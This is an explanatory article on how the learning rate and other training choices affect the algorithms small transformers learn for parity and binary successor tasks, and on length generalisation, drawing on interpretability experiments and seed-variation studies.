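# How the learning rate changes the algorithm a neural network learns, and what this means for longer inputs

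## Learning rates, learned algorithms and length generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and runs the network on examples. A loss function measures how wrong the answers are, and an optimisation procedure shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, many thousands of times. The learning rate, or step size, scales each shift. The learned algorithm is the series of steps by which the trained network gets from an input to an output. These steps emerge from training without anyone writing them down. Two networks can reach the same score on a task with different learned algorithms, and they may behave differently only on inputs unlike the training examples. Longer inputs are a common case, and length generalisation means correct performance on sequences longer than any in training.

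### How training moves the weights

The basic method is gradient descent. For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss rises if that weight increases slightly. Each update moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a single weight w has loss w², so that the gradient is 2w and the best value is 0, and training starts at w = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and gradually approaches 0. With 0.9, it overshoots to −0.8, then returns to 0.64, and still approaches 0. With 1.1, it moves to −1.2, then 1.44, and gets further from 0 at every step. Real training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, and optimisers such as Adam rescale it separately for each weight, but the learning rate still multiplies the result.

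The learning rate is usually seen as a control on the speed and stability of training. A typical example is *Nuclear mass predictions based on deep neural network and finite-range droplet model* (2023), a physics paper whose appendix compares four rates. At 0.1 the weights oscillated and the error stayed high. After 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the error on held-out data was about 0.27 MeV at a rate of 0.01, 0.43 MeV at 0.001 and 0.54 MeV at 0.0001. The physicists chose 0.01, and these results gave them no reason to investigate the rate further.

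The learning rate can change during training. Warm-up raises it from near zero over the first updates, when the weights are still random and large steps can harm training. Decay lowers it later so that the weights can settle. *Data-driven Algorithm Selection and Parameter Tuning* (2019) compares a constant rate with a simple decay schedule that multiplies the rate by a fixed factor after every set number of epochs. When training uses a schedule, "the learning rate" often means its peak value.

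Much of the research on length generalisation concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token of the input and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. Write aᵢ for the vector at position i, d for its length, and K, Q and V for three matrices of weights. For position j, a head gives each position i that it may read (in a language model, j itself and everything before it) the score

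score(i, j) = ⟨K aᵢ, Q aⱼ⟩ / √d

and then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Its output is the average of the vectors V aᵢ with those numbers as weights. If one score dwarfs the rest, the head in effect copies from a single position. If all scores are equal, it takes a plain average. After the heads, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

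### Parity, computed in two ways

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. One method is to read the string from left to right and keep a single running bit, which starts at 0 and flips at each 1. For 01101, the running bit after each digit is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means "odd".

Another method, which suits a transformer well, counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd. For 01101, a head that averages over all five positions outputs 3/5, which together with the length gives a count of 3, and the feed-forward network only has to map 3 to "odd". But the correct output alternates between even and odd each time the count goes up by one, and training determines the network's output only for counts that occur in the data. If no training string has more than five bits, the lookup table has entries for 0 to 5, and both methods are right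 on every training string.

Now take 1110111, with seven bits and six 1s.

| Bit read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Count so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The running bit ends at 0, which correctly gives "even". The flip at the seventh bit is the same operation as the flip at the first, and it was used many times in training. The count ends at 6, and the lookup table has no entry for 6. The network must still produce an output, so it gives whatever its feed-forward weights happen to produce at 6, a value that no training example ever corrected. The lookup fails because of the number of 1s rather than the length of the string. It would still work on a nine-bit string with only two 1s, provided the head still counted correctly.

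### What two networks can share

The two methods agree on the training distribution, the range of inputs from which the training examples come, but not on all inputs. Even methods that agree on every input may carry out different internal computations.

Two algorithms can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2023) describes a divide-and-conquer method for parity that cuts the string into short chunks, finds the parity of each, and merges the results until one bit remains. For 1110111 in chunks of two, the chunks give 0, 1, 0, 1, a merge gives 1, 1, and a final merge gives 0. Like the running bit, this method is correct at every length, but it never computes the running bit's sequence of intermediate values. Chi and colleagues built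 a modified transformer around this idea and trained it on strings of length 40. Its accuracy stayed at 100% on lengths 41 to 500, while an ordinary transformer averaged 50.1%, about the same as random guessing.

Training data alone cannot determine which rule a network learns for inputs longer than those it was trained on. Let f be the correct rule, and let g be a function that agrees with f on every string of up to N bits and gives the opposite answer on every longer one. A training set with no string longer than N fits f and g equally well, however many examples it has. If a trained network computes f rather than g, the reason must be the architecture, the starting weights or the optimisation procedure. Training on inputs and answers could not determine the internal computation even if it covered every length, since the running bit and divide-and-conquer always give the same answers.

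This argument needs a qualification, because a transformer of a given size cannot compute every function and may be unable to compute g. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and have no position codes. They proved that if two of these transformers agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. C depends on the size of the networks, the precision and the alphabet. Agreement only up to a shorter length gives no guarantee. With random training strings whose maximum length is exactly C, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows like the alphabet size to the power C, which is a factor of about a billion for two symbols and C = 30. Longer training strings reduce this number quickly. The guarantee does not cover parity, because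 the proof uses the fact that these transformers correspond to automata that never return to a state once they have left it, whereas an automaton for parity has to go back and forth between "even" and "odd" for as long as the input lasts.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no algorithm can compute a training length sufficient to determine a transformer's behaviour at all lengths if the transformer has two or more layers and the precision inside its attention grows with the input. If the precision is fixed, a training length exponential in the size of the solution is enough, and in the worst case necessary. Both results assume an ideal learner that sees every string up to the given length and fits all of them perfectly. Actual training uses only a sample of strings, and which of the solutions that fit the sample the network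 learns depends on the training process.

### Transformers that count

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that transformers do learn the counting kind of solution. They fine-tuned (trained further) Google's LaMDA language models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits according to the main text, but 3 to 20 according to the appendix. On test strings of up to 40 bits, every model failed at lengths beyond those in training, and model size made little difference.

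A second experiment separated the length of the string from the number of 1s. Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Within that range accuracy was 100%. Outside it, average accuracy was no better than guessing, even though the strings were no longer. Accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% because the model tended to give one fixed answer to strings with many 1s and the other to strings with few. This pattern is easier to explain if the model used a lookup that didn't cover those counts than if it kept a running bit.

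In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied automata, of which parity is one example. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols, and the parity machine, with two states, is among the simplest. They trained small transformers to reproduce the state sequences of 19 automata on inputs of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the answers right on fresh inputs from the training distribution. Memorisation cannot explain this, since training used at most a million sequences and even a two-letter alphabet allows 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length.

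They called these solutions shortcuts. In most of the literature, a shortcut is a computation that gives right answers on typical training inputs without following the rule that defines the task. Liu and colleagues instead use the word for a family of networks, one for each input length, whose number of layers grows more slowly than that length. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly correct, as divide-and-conquer parity is, but it can fail if training has learned it only in part. For example, their one-layer construction for parity adds up the 1s and then computes the remainder on division by two, and the part that computes the remainder must have been trained on a given sum to be reliable for it.

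The trained networks behaved accordingly. When Liu and colleagues changed the probability of a 1 from the one half used in training, accuracy on parity dropped, and it was low on counts that had been rare in training. In 100 fair coin tosses the number of heads almost always falls between 35 and 65, so training provides few or no examples for most of the table. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. Unfamiliar position codes were only part of the reason, because randomly shifting the positions during training, which made every later code familiar, improved the results but did not fix the problem. Having the transformer write out its intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones did fix it, since this pushes the transformer towards the running bit. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from one symbol to the next by design, kept perfect accuracy without such help.

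Neither group established that its networks count by analysing their internals. Liu and colleagues offered counting as one possible explanation, tested it against accuracy at each count, and looked at a few attention patterns, but said they did not have a full account of the mechanism. For parity, the behavioural evidence makes counting the best interpretation, though such evidence alone could not distinguish between two solutions that fail on the same inputs.

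### Parity in 2025 and 2026

Later work has separated the question of whether any setting of the weights computes parity at all lengths from whether training finds one. Such weights exist, given enough layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the minimum is two layers. They ruled out one layer by counting the single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. This average is n for parity, because every flip changes the answer, but at most about √n for a one-layer transformer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' one-layer construction, which uses a separate network for each length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also gave a four-layer construction with ordinary attention and position codes that do not depend on input length, which removes several unrealistic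 features of earlier designs.

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes parity as expressible but extremely hard to train to high accuracy, and attributes this to the same sensitivity to single flips. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, report that transformers fail to extend parity to longer strings even when no string contains more than 50 of the symbols to be counted. This is surprising because existing theory predicts that transformers will generalise on the capped task. They explain the failure by the length of the formula the task needs. "More than k" takes one comparison, and its length grows only with the number of digits in k. Capped parity, in the same formal language, has to list every possible even count (0, 2, 4 and so on up to the cap), which amounts to a lookup table. Their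 upper bound on the training examples needed grows exponentially with the cap for parity, but only polynomially for the comparison, on which transformers did generalise almost perfectly. They note that an upper bound cannot prove that parity needs that many examples, but the experimental results fit the difference between the two bounds.

The results above apply to transformers that must give the answer at once. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for parity when the network writes out intermediate steps, and a much less favourable one when it does not. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) goes further and lets the model delete tokens, so it can remove 0s and pairs of 1s until at most one 1 is left. That model had about 200 parameters and was trained on strings of length two, and it was correct at every length tested. Changes like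 these make the solution that generalises easy to learn.

### A second role for the learning rate

Changing the learning rate is a much smaller change than any of these, because it leaves the architecture, the data and the form of the answer as they were. Yet Anil and colleagues found that it mattered for length generalisation. They compared parity runs that had the same model, the same data and roughly the same loss on the training distribution. The runs differed only in settings such as the learning rate and batch size, but they generalised very differently to longer inputs. The researchers searched over constant learning rates of 0.002, 0.0002 and 0.00002, and preferred the largest that kept training stable, because larger rates had given them the best results on longer strings.

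The claim to test is that the learning rate can affect which computation a network learns, as well as the speed and stability of training. On the usual view, it affects only speed and stability, so runs that reach the same loss should behave alike. The observation conflicts with that view but does not prove the claim, because batch size varied along with the learning rate and nobody looked inside the networks to see whether a different computation produced the better scores. A larger rate might simply have produced a table with better coverage. Small transformers that add one to a binary number provide a more specific case, in which the difference involves an identifiable component, the recursion head.

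## The binary successor experiment

The successor of a number is the next whole number. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers to compute successors in binary and worked out which method the networks had learned. In the parity experiments, the evidence for counting came mainly from the pattern of errors. Zhang and colleagues tested their networks more directly, by altering tokens and position codes while a network was writing its answer and recording what it wrote next.

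They wanted to know whether a transformer trained only on inputs and outputs can learn recursive functions, which are common in computer programs and in proofs that a computer checks. They had not set out to study the learning rate, but when they varied it, they were surprised to find that one attention head took on a special role at large rates but not at small ones. A year later, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported the same finding more cautiously in an extended version, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*.

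### Adding one by recursion

A recursive function applies itself to smaller and smaller parts of its input until it reaches a case it can answer directly. Adding one to a binary number works this way. Starting from the right, the function changes each 1 to a 0 until it reaches a 0, which it changes to a 1.

Zhang and colleagues wrote binary numbers with three tokens. The token 01 is the leading 1 that every positive binary number has, and X0 and X1 are the further digits 0 and 1. With the lowest digit first, three rules define the successor function s, where b is the rest of the number:

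s(01) = X0 01

s(X0 b) = X1 b

s(X1 b) = X0 s(b)

The first rule gives two as the successor of one. The second changes a lowest digit of 0 to 1 and leaves the other digits unchanged. The third changes a lowest digit of 1 to 0 and applies the function again to the remaining digits, like carrying in school arithmetic.

Eleven is 1011 in binary, or X1 X1 X0 01 with the lowest digit first. The third rule turns the first X1 into X0 and leaves s(X1 X0 01) to be worked out. The same rule turns the next X1 into X0 and leaves s(X0 01). The second rule then gives X1 01, and the carry stops. The complete answer is X0 X0 X1 01, which is 1100, or twelve. Seven is 111, and the rules give

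s(X1 X1 01) = X0 s(X1 01) = X0 X0 s(01) = X0 X0 X0 01,

which is 1000, or eight. Both calculations take three rule applications, and this count is the recursion depth of the input. They end differently, however. The carry in 1011 stops at a 0. In 111 there is no 0 to stop it, so it runs through the whole number and the answer is one digit longer than the input. This happens for every number that consists only of 1s, and for no other number.

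The researchers trained separate networks on each of two token orders. The reverse order puts the lowest digit first, as in the rules above. The natural order puts the leading digit first, as people write numbers.

| Number | Binary | Natural order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1011 | 01 X0 X1 X1 | X1 X1 X0 01 |
| 12 | 1100 | 01 X1 X0 X0 | X0 X0 X1 01 |
| 7 | 111 | 01 X1 X1 | X1 X1 01 |
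| 8 | 1000 | 01 X0 X0 X0 | X0 X0 X0 01 |

The order matters because the network writes its answer from left to right. In reverse order, each digit of the answer depends only on the input digits up to the same place, whereas in natural order an early digit can depend on the last input digit. For example, 1010 and 1011 differ only in their final digit, but their successors, 1011 and 1100, differ from the second digit on. A natural-order network must therefore determine how far the carry will reach before it writes the second digit.

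### The networks and their training data

The networks were encoder-decoder transformers, in which an encoder reads the whole input at once and a decoder writes the output one token at a time. The decoder uses self-attention to read from the tokens it has already written and cross-attention to read from the encoder's vectors. The encoder and decoder each had two layers, with two heads and vectors of length 128. At each step the network output its most probable next token, and an answer counted as correct only if every token matched.

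Zhang and colleagues chose this architecture after a preliminary experiment on reversing strings. They trained three kinds of transformer on strings of length 10 to 37 until each was perfect on the training data and on new strings of the same lengths, then tested them on strings up to length 50. The encoder-decoder network performed best on the longer strings. The scores of the encoder-only and decoder-only networks fell rapidly, even though all three networks had scored the same at the training lengths.

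The training data for the successor task were the numbers from 1 to n, each paired with its successor. The largest n was 131,072 (2¹⁷), so the largest training set included every number of up to 17 bits. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues describe a test set of random strings of 18 to 41 bits, so the longest test inputs had more than twice as many bits as any training input.

These networks used sinusoidal position codes, which are fixed vectors of sines and cosines, a different one for each position, that the network adds to the token vectors. A network trained on at most 17 digits would otherwise never have processed the code for position 30 during training. The researchers therefore put random amounts of padding before the numbers, so that digits appeared at many different positions, and required the network to reproduce the padding as well. Liu and colleagues had shifted positions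 at random in their automata experiments for the same reason. In the string-reversal experiment, networks trained without the padding performed poorly on longer strings.

Recursion depth was very uneven in the training data. Half of all binary numbers end in 0 and need one rule application, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. Only one number of each length consists entirely of 1s, so the 131,072 training numbers include just 17 of them. A network could get all 17 wrong and still score 99.987% on the training data.

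### The recursion head

After training, the researchers plotted which tokens each head read from. They called one head in the last decoder layer a recursion head. It was present in both token orders but had a different function in each.

In the natural-order answer 01 X1 X0 X0, for example, when the output changes from X1 to X0, the head begins to read from the last token before the change, which marks where the run of X0s began. It continues to read mostly from that token until the end of the sequence.

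In the reverse-order answer, X0 X0 X1 01, the run of X0s comes first. The head reads from X1 tokens that the decoder has already written. The first X1 marks where the carry has stopped, and everything after it matches the input. So in both orders the head separates the digits that change from those that do not, but it uses the end of the changed segment in reverse order and the start in the other order.

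In some encoder heads, tokens also attended to other tokens of the same kind. But Zhang and colleagues found nothing interesting in the cross-attention maps. This is slightly odd, because all the information the decoder gets about the input must pass through cross-attention, even if a plot of the attention does not show it.

Attention maps are correlational evidence, and the researchers acknowledged that a head may read from a token without affecting the answer. They used perturbations to get causal evidence, deliberately changing a token or position code while the decoder was running.

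### How perturbations revealed the algorithm

For the first perturbation, the researchers used the natural order and randomly inserted, removed or flipped tokens that the decoder had already written. The network could still write the rest of the sequence correctly, so its next tokens depended little on the identity of the earlier ones.

Changing the position codes had a much larger effect. When the researchers moved the code for the last digit before the carry segment to a random place in the output, the network next wrote an X1 and then a run of X0s, as if the carry segment started there. When they gave an earlier token the code for the last position before the end, the network stopped immediately. With these two interventions, they could choose where the run of X0s started and where the answer ended without altering the input.

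From these responses they reconstructed the natural-order algorithm:

1. Use the input to find two positions: the last digit that stays the same, and the end of the answer.
2. Copy the input up to the first position.
3. Write one X1.
4. Write X0 until the second position, then stop.

For 01 X0 X1 X1 (eleven), only the leading 01 stays the same. The network copies it, writes X1, and fills the remaining two places with X0, which gives 01 X1 X0 X0. For 01 X0 X1 X0 (ten), the first three tokens stay the same. The network copies them and writes X1, which leaves no places to fill with X0. In the researchers' pseudocode for the algorithm, the encoder supplies both positions, and the decoder compares its current position code with them at every step.

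This procedure is correct for every number that contains at least one 0, whatever its length. It changes the last 0 to 1, keeps the digits before it, and changes the digits after it, which are all 1s, to 0s. It is not recursive, so the network does not apply the same rule to smaller and smaller numbers or process a carry digit by digit. Unlike the counting method for parity, whose lookup table ended at the largest count in the training data, the successor algorithm has no such limit, provided that the network finds the two positions correctly in longer inputs.

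When the digits were in reverse order, the network learned a different algorithm. It first used the input to find where the first X1 of the answer belongs and wrote X0s up to that position. At each step it also checked its own output for an X1, and once there was one, it copied the remaining digits from the input.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing an X0 in the decoder's output to X1 too early. For example, 23 is 10111, or X1 X1 X1 X0 01 in reverse order, and the correct answer starts with three X0s. Suppose the decoder has written two of them and the experimenter changes the second to X1. If an X1 in the output triggers copying, the network should now copy the last three input tokens, X1 X0 01, even though the correct answer ends in X0 X1 01. The network copied the remaining tokens perfectly in about 93.15% of such tests. In the others, it began to write X1 tokens and departed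 from the predicted behaviour after a few tokens.

The networks learned different procedures for the same function depending on token order. The natural-order network was robust to wrong tokens in its output but highly sensitive to wrong positions. A single wrong token was enough to switch the reverse-order network from one mode to the other. For each order, the researchers could describe the procedure and predict the effect of an intervention on it.

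### The inputs on which the algorithm fails

The natural-order algorithm writes an X1 after the last digit that stays the same. In a number made up only of 1s, such as 111, every digit changes, so the X1 would go before the first digit, in the padding. An algorithm that treated the number as 0111 would put the new leading 1 there. But in this encoding a leading 1 is the token 01, while the learned procedure would write X1.

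Zhang and colleagues found that the network failed on these inputs every time. It usually wrote the correct tokens, 01 followed by X0s, but stopped one token too soon. For example, the 18-digit input is 262,143, and its successor is 262,144, which in binary is a 1 followed by eighteen 0s. With one X0 missing, the network's answer is 131,072, about half the input.

The study's best-known figure comes from this experiment. When natural-order networks trained with the larger learning rate gave a wrong answer, 91% of those answers had exactly one X0 too few. The abstract presents this as a correct prediction of 91% of failure cases. The figure doesn't measure how often the networks were wrong overall.

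Numbers consisting entirely of 1s accounted for 91% of failures partly because of how the test set was composed. The researchers evaluated every possible recursion depth at each length, and these numbers are found at the greatest depths. Among random 18-bit numbers, only one in 131,072 consists entirely of 1s, and the share halves with every further bit. On a random test set, the same network would almost never have made this error, and other errors would have made up most of the failures.

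The reconstructed algorithm has no step for numbers without a 0, which implies that the network should fail on them. The network's failure on all of them confirms this. It is less clear whether the form of the error was also predicted. Taken literally, the algorithm would begin the answer with X1, but the researchers say they learned "from observation" that the network began with 01 and then ended early. They could have identified the failing inputs in advance from the algorithm alone, but they explained the missing X0 only after observing it.

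In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues add that nobody can identify these edge cases beforehand without understanding what the network has learned. This seems too strong, because the definition of the successor function lists s(01) as a separate rule, and a careful tester would try inputs that reach it. But the reconstruction does explain why this case fails while an equally long carry that stops at a 0 can succeed.

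### Whether the failure was avoidable

A transformer of this kind can handle numbers that consist only of 1s. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues outlined how to set a transformer's weights so that it computes successors correctly up to any fixed length. This transformer finds the run of X1s at the low end of the number, checks which token comes next, and treats 01 differently from X0. The networks in the experiment had learned a procedure without that check.

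The data was part of the reason. The researchers repeated training with extra copies of two kinds of rare input, numbers whose carry runs through to the leading digit (such as 111) and numbers whose carry stops just before it (such as 1011). In both token orders, the extra copies considerably improved accuracy on the rare inputs and had little effect on the rest. When the researchers instead kept the original data and multiplied the gradients from the rare inputs, performance on ordinary inputs got worse. The two methods put similar emphasis on the same examples, so their different results are further evidence that details of the update procedure affect what a network learns.

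Breaking the task into steps worked much better. Let S be a token that marks where the successor function still has to be applied. One step of the calculation then replaces a pair of neighbouring tokens:

S X0 → X1

S X1 → X0 S

S 01 → X0 01

Starting from S X1 X1 01, the first step gives X0 S X1 01, the second gives X0 X0 S 01, and the third gives X0 X0 X0 01. The researchers trained one- and two-layer transformers to carry out a single step. In both token orders, accuracy stayed above 99% at every depth, even on inputs 18 to 20 tokens longer than any in training. They also sketched by hand a single-layer network that performs one step. In this network, attention fetches the token to the left of each position, and the feed-forward part recognises the pair and replaces it. A stack of these layers, one for each level of recursion, would compute the whole successor.

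A second task, which appears in both papers, gave a similar result. The network must list the labels of a binary tree, in which each node can have a left and a right branch. For a tree with a at the top, c on the left and t on the right, pre-order traversal gives a, c, t and in-order traversal gives c, a, t. The written form of the tree already has the labels in pre-order, so a network can solve the pre-order task by copying the labels and skipping the brackets. The attention maps suggest that the networks did this. They succeeded at pre-order traversal on trees they had not seen, but failed completely at full in-order traversal, where no such method works, though they could learn individual steps of it.

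Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned several pre-trained language models on the successor data. GPT-2, a decoder-only model from 2019, reached near-perfect training accuracy but generalised less well than encoder-decoder models of the T5 family. Reverse order was easier than natural order for the pre-trained models, as it was for the small ones.

### The learning-rate comparison

The researchers used a schedule with warm-up and decay, and controlled its overall size with a constant C. Both papers print it as

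learning rate = C × √d × min(1/√s, s/√(S³)),

where d is the length of the vectors, s is the number of the current update, and S is the number of warm-up updates. At first the second term in the brackets is smaller, so the rate rises in proportion to s. When s reaches S the two terms are equal and the rate is at its peak. After that it falls in proportion to 1/√s.

The factor √d is probably a misprint. Zhang and colleagues say they followed the schedule of the original transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues' *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which has 1/√d. For d = 128 the two versions differ by a factor of 128. For example, with C = 1 and 4,000 warm-up updates, the printed formula gives a peak of about 0.18 and the original about 0.0014. Only the second value lies within the range that Anil and colleagues searched in their parity experiments, so it looks much more realistic. Anyone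 repeating the experiment would need to know the absolute learning rates, but the comparison holds under either formula, because C = 1 gives ten times the rate of C = 0.1 at every update.

Zhang and colleagues report numerical results for C = 1 and C = 0.1, and show attention maps for a series of values. In the natural order, the recursion head's pattern was present when C was close to 1, faded as C decreased, and was absent at small rates. They describe the change as gradual, with one head becoming more specialised as the rate increased. The maps show no sign of an abrupt switch from one kind of network to another.

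The researchers also compared networks trained at different rates by moving their position codes and measuring how often the output changed as the reconstructed algorithm predicts. On longer sequences, networks trained at smaller rates followed the algorithm less reliably. This is stronger evidence than the attention maps because it shows how an intervention affects the output, but the connection between the two is still indirect. The researchers could have tested whether the recursion head was responsible for the difference by removing it from a network trained at C = 1 and checking whether its responses then resembled those at C = 0.1. They report no such ablation for the successor task.

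The experiment measured accuracy on longer numbers for models trained on sets of different sizes, averaging over all recursion depths possible in each range of lengths. Each setting had three runs with different seeds, which may be too few. Most failures occurred at the greatest recursion depth possible for each length.

The clearest difference in accuracy appeared when the researchers restricted the training data to shallow recursion. One set of experiments excluded numbers with a depth above three, and another excluded those above six. If depth counts rule applications, a limit of three excludes only about one number in eight, but these include every number with a long carry. Under these restrictions, natural-order networks trained at the small rate lost much more test accuracy than those trained at the large rate, while their training accuracy remained near-perfect.

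The reconstructed algorithm may explain these results. A network that fills places with X0 until it reaches a stopping position can produce a run of ten X0s even if its training data had no run longer than three, because each X0 results from the same comparison of positions. A network that follows this procedure only loosely may depend more on the specific runs in its training data. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, but it fits both the weaker response to perturbations and the larger loss of accuracy.

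In reverse order, the depth limit did not severely affect networks trained at either learning rate, and the large gap between the rates did not appear. The researchers give no explanation, but a likely reason is that the reverse-order task is more local. Until the carry stops, each output digit depends only on the input digit at the same place, and after that the network copies the remaining digits. The learning rate may matter less when the data make a good procedure easy to find. The reverse-order result limits the claim about the learning rate, which mattered much less in this order even though the numbers and architecture were the same.

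### Whether both rates fitted the training data equally well

The comparison is interesting because the networks seemed to do about equally well in training. Zhang and colleagues describe the training accuracy of the small-rate networks with restricted depth as near-perfect, and in 2024 they say the same of their default networks on the successor task. However, they do not give separate training accuracies for C = 1 and C = 0.1.

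An accuracy of 99.9% on 131,072 numbers still leaves 131 errors, almost eight times as many as there are numbers consisting only of 1s. Two networks can also have the same accuracy but different losses, because accuracy depends only on whether the most probable token is right, not on how probable it was. The published results do not rule out that a network with a small learning rate was simply less far along in its training.

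### Attempts to read recursion depth from the vectors

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of recursion in the networks' internal vectors at both learning rates. They used probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from these vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information in an easily accessible form.

| Property and source of the vectors | Natural, C = 1 | Natural, C = 0.1 | Reverse, C = 1 | Reverse, C = 0.1 |
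|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the input needs a carry (encoder average) | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Recursion depth of the input (encoder average) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Recursion depth at each token (encoder) | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Recursion depth at each token (decoder) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The numbers are accuracies on test data. The researchers considered the first two probes failures and concluded that they had no evidence of an explicitly recursive algorithm. The decoder vectors held some information about depth in natural order, which fits a procedure based on position.

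The table is inconclusive as a comparison between learning rates. In natural order, the probe for carries did better at C = 1 than at C = 0.1, which might mean that the larger rate produced a clearer internal distinction between the two cases. But the decoder probe did about equally well at both rates (0.54 and 0.53), even though the recursion head, which is in the decoder, was absent at small rates.

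In natural order, the token-level encoder probe scored 0.52 at C = 0.1, twice its score at C = 1. If this is correct, the small-rate network's encoder held much more information about recursion depth, which would be direct evidence of an internal difference. But the accompanying text says that the encoder vectors lack this information, and it makes no exception for this network. The probe's training and test scores, 0.62 and 0.52, are also identical to those of the same network's carry probe. A copying error would explain both the identical scores and the conflict with the text.

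### From "different algorithms" to "precision"

Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in a section heading that learning rates affect learned algorithms and generalisation. In their summary of findings, they write that the model "appears to learn *different algorithms* for different learning rates" (emphasis in original). In the section itself, they write a little more cautiously that the model may be learning different algorithms.

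In 2024, Zhang and colleagues dropped this wording. They begin the corresponding section, headed "Generalization", by writing that learning rates affect "the model's precision in executing the algorithms". They still report the difference in attention patterns and still find it surprising, but they now write that it "could suggest behavioral differences" that might lead to different generalisation.

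The 2023 and 2024 accounts differ on what the learning rate changed. In the 2023 account, a network trained at a small rate computes successors by a different method. In the 2024 account, it uses the same method but makes more mistakes, for example by starting to write X0s in the wrong place in a long input. Either could lower accuracy on longer numbers. The recursion head fades gradually and the response to perturbations weakens gradually, which fits the 2024 account rather well. The absence of the head at small rates gives some support to the 2023 account, since a network without it must produce its X0s in some other way, even if the results are similar.

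The more cautious wording fits the published evidence better. To show that two networks use different algorithms, it helps to describe both algorithms. For the two token orders, the researchers gave pseudocode for both and showed that interventions had different effects. For the two learning rates, they described only one natural-order algorithm and found that small-rate networks followed it less well. They did not identify an alternative procedure for those networks. Whether a less precise version of a procedure counts as a different algorithm depends on the definition of an algorithm.

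The wording changed without a new experiment on learning rates. The 2024 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adds an author, experiments with pre-trained models and the attempts to repair the rare cases. For the successor networks, it repeats the 91% and 93.15% figures and describes the same effects of the learning rate on attention, perturbations and accuracy. It is therefore a revised account of the original experiment, not an independent replication. Neither is a workshop poster by Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, *On The Ability of Transformers To Learn Recursive Patterns*, whose abstract is nearly identical to that of the 2023 paper. All three publications come from the same group, and their evidence on learning rates concerns one small architecture and one task.

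## Separating the learning rate from seeds and training progress

In Zhang and colleagues' natural-order networks, small learning rates were associated with a missing recursion head and a larger drop in accuracy on long numbers. This association alone does not show that the learning rate is the cause. Two networks trained at different rates may differ by chance, or because one has made less training progress. Other settings may also change along with the rate, and an effect found in one set-up may not exist in another. Each of these possibilities can be tested with a different control.

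### Variation between seeds

Two runs with identical settings but different seeds start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained transformers with 25 million parameters to add decimal numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. They wrote each number with its lowest digit first, and marked matching digits with the same letter to help the network line up the two numbers. Without the reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

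Ten of their runs had the same settings and data order and differed only in the starting weights. After 10,000 of 50,000 updates, all ten had a training loss near zero and were perfect on new sums of the training lengths. On 100-digit sums, the best run got more than 98% right, while two got almost none right. Another 15 runs combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Changing only the data order also made a large difference, although some starting weights did well with every order.

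Variation on this scale makes it hard to compare learning rates. Zhou and colleagues judged 0.0003 the best rate for 100-digit sums, and repeated most experiments five times. Suppose 20% of runs fail at every learning rate. Five runs would then include no failures about 33% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time, so one rate could easily look more reliable than another that is equally good.

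In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many more networks, with 200 seeds per model size on addition and 250 on a counting task (given 5 and 9, write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9). At many sizes, the accuracies on longer inputs fell into two clusters, one high and one low, with few runs in between. The clusters were still there when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so they did not result from marking whole answers right or wrong. An average over such runs can be misleading. If half the networks score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50%, but no network scores close to that.

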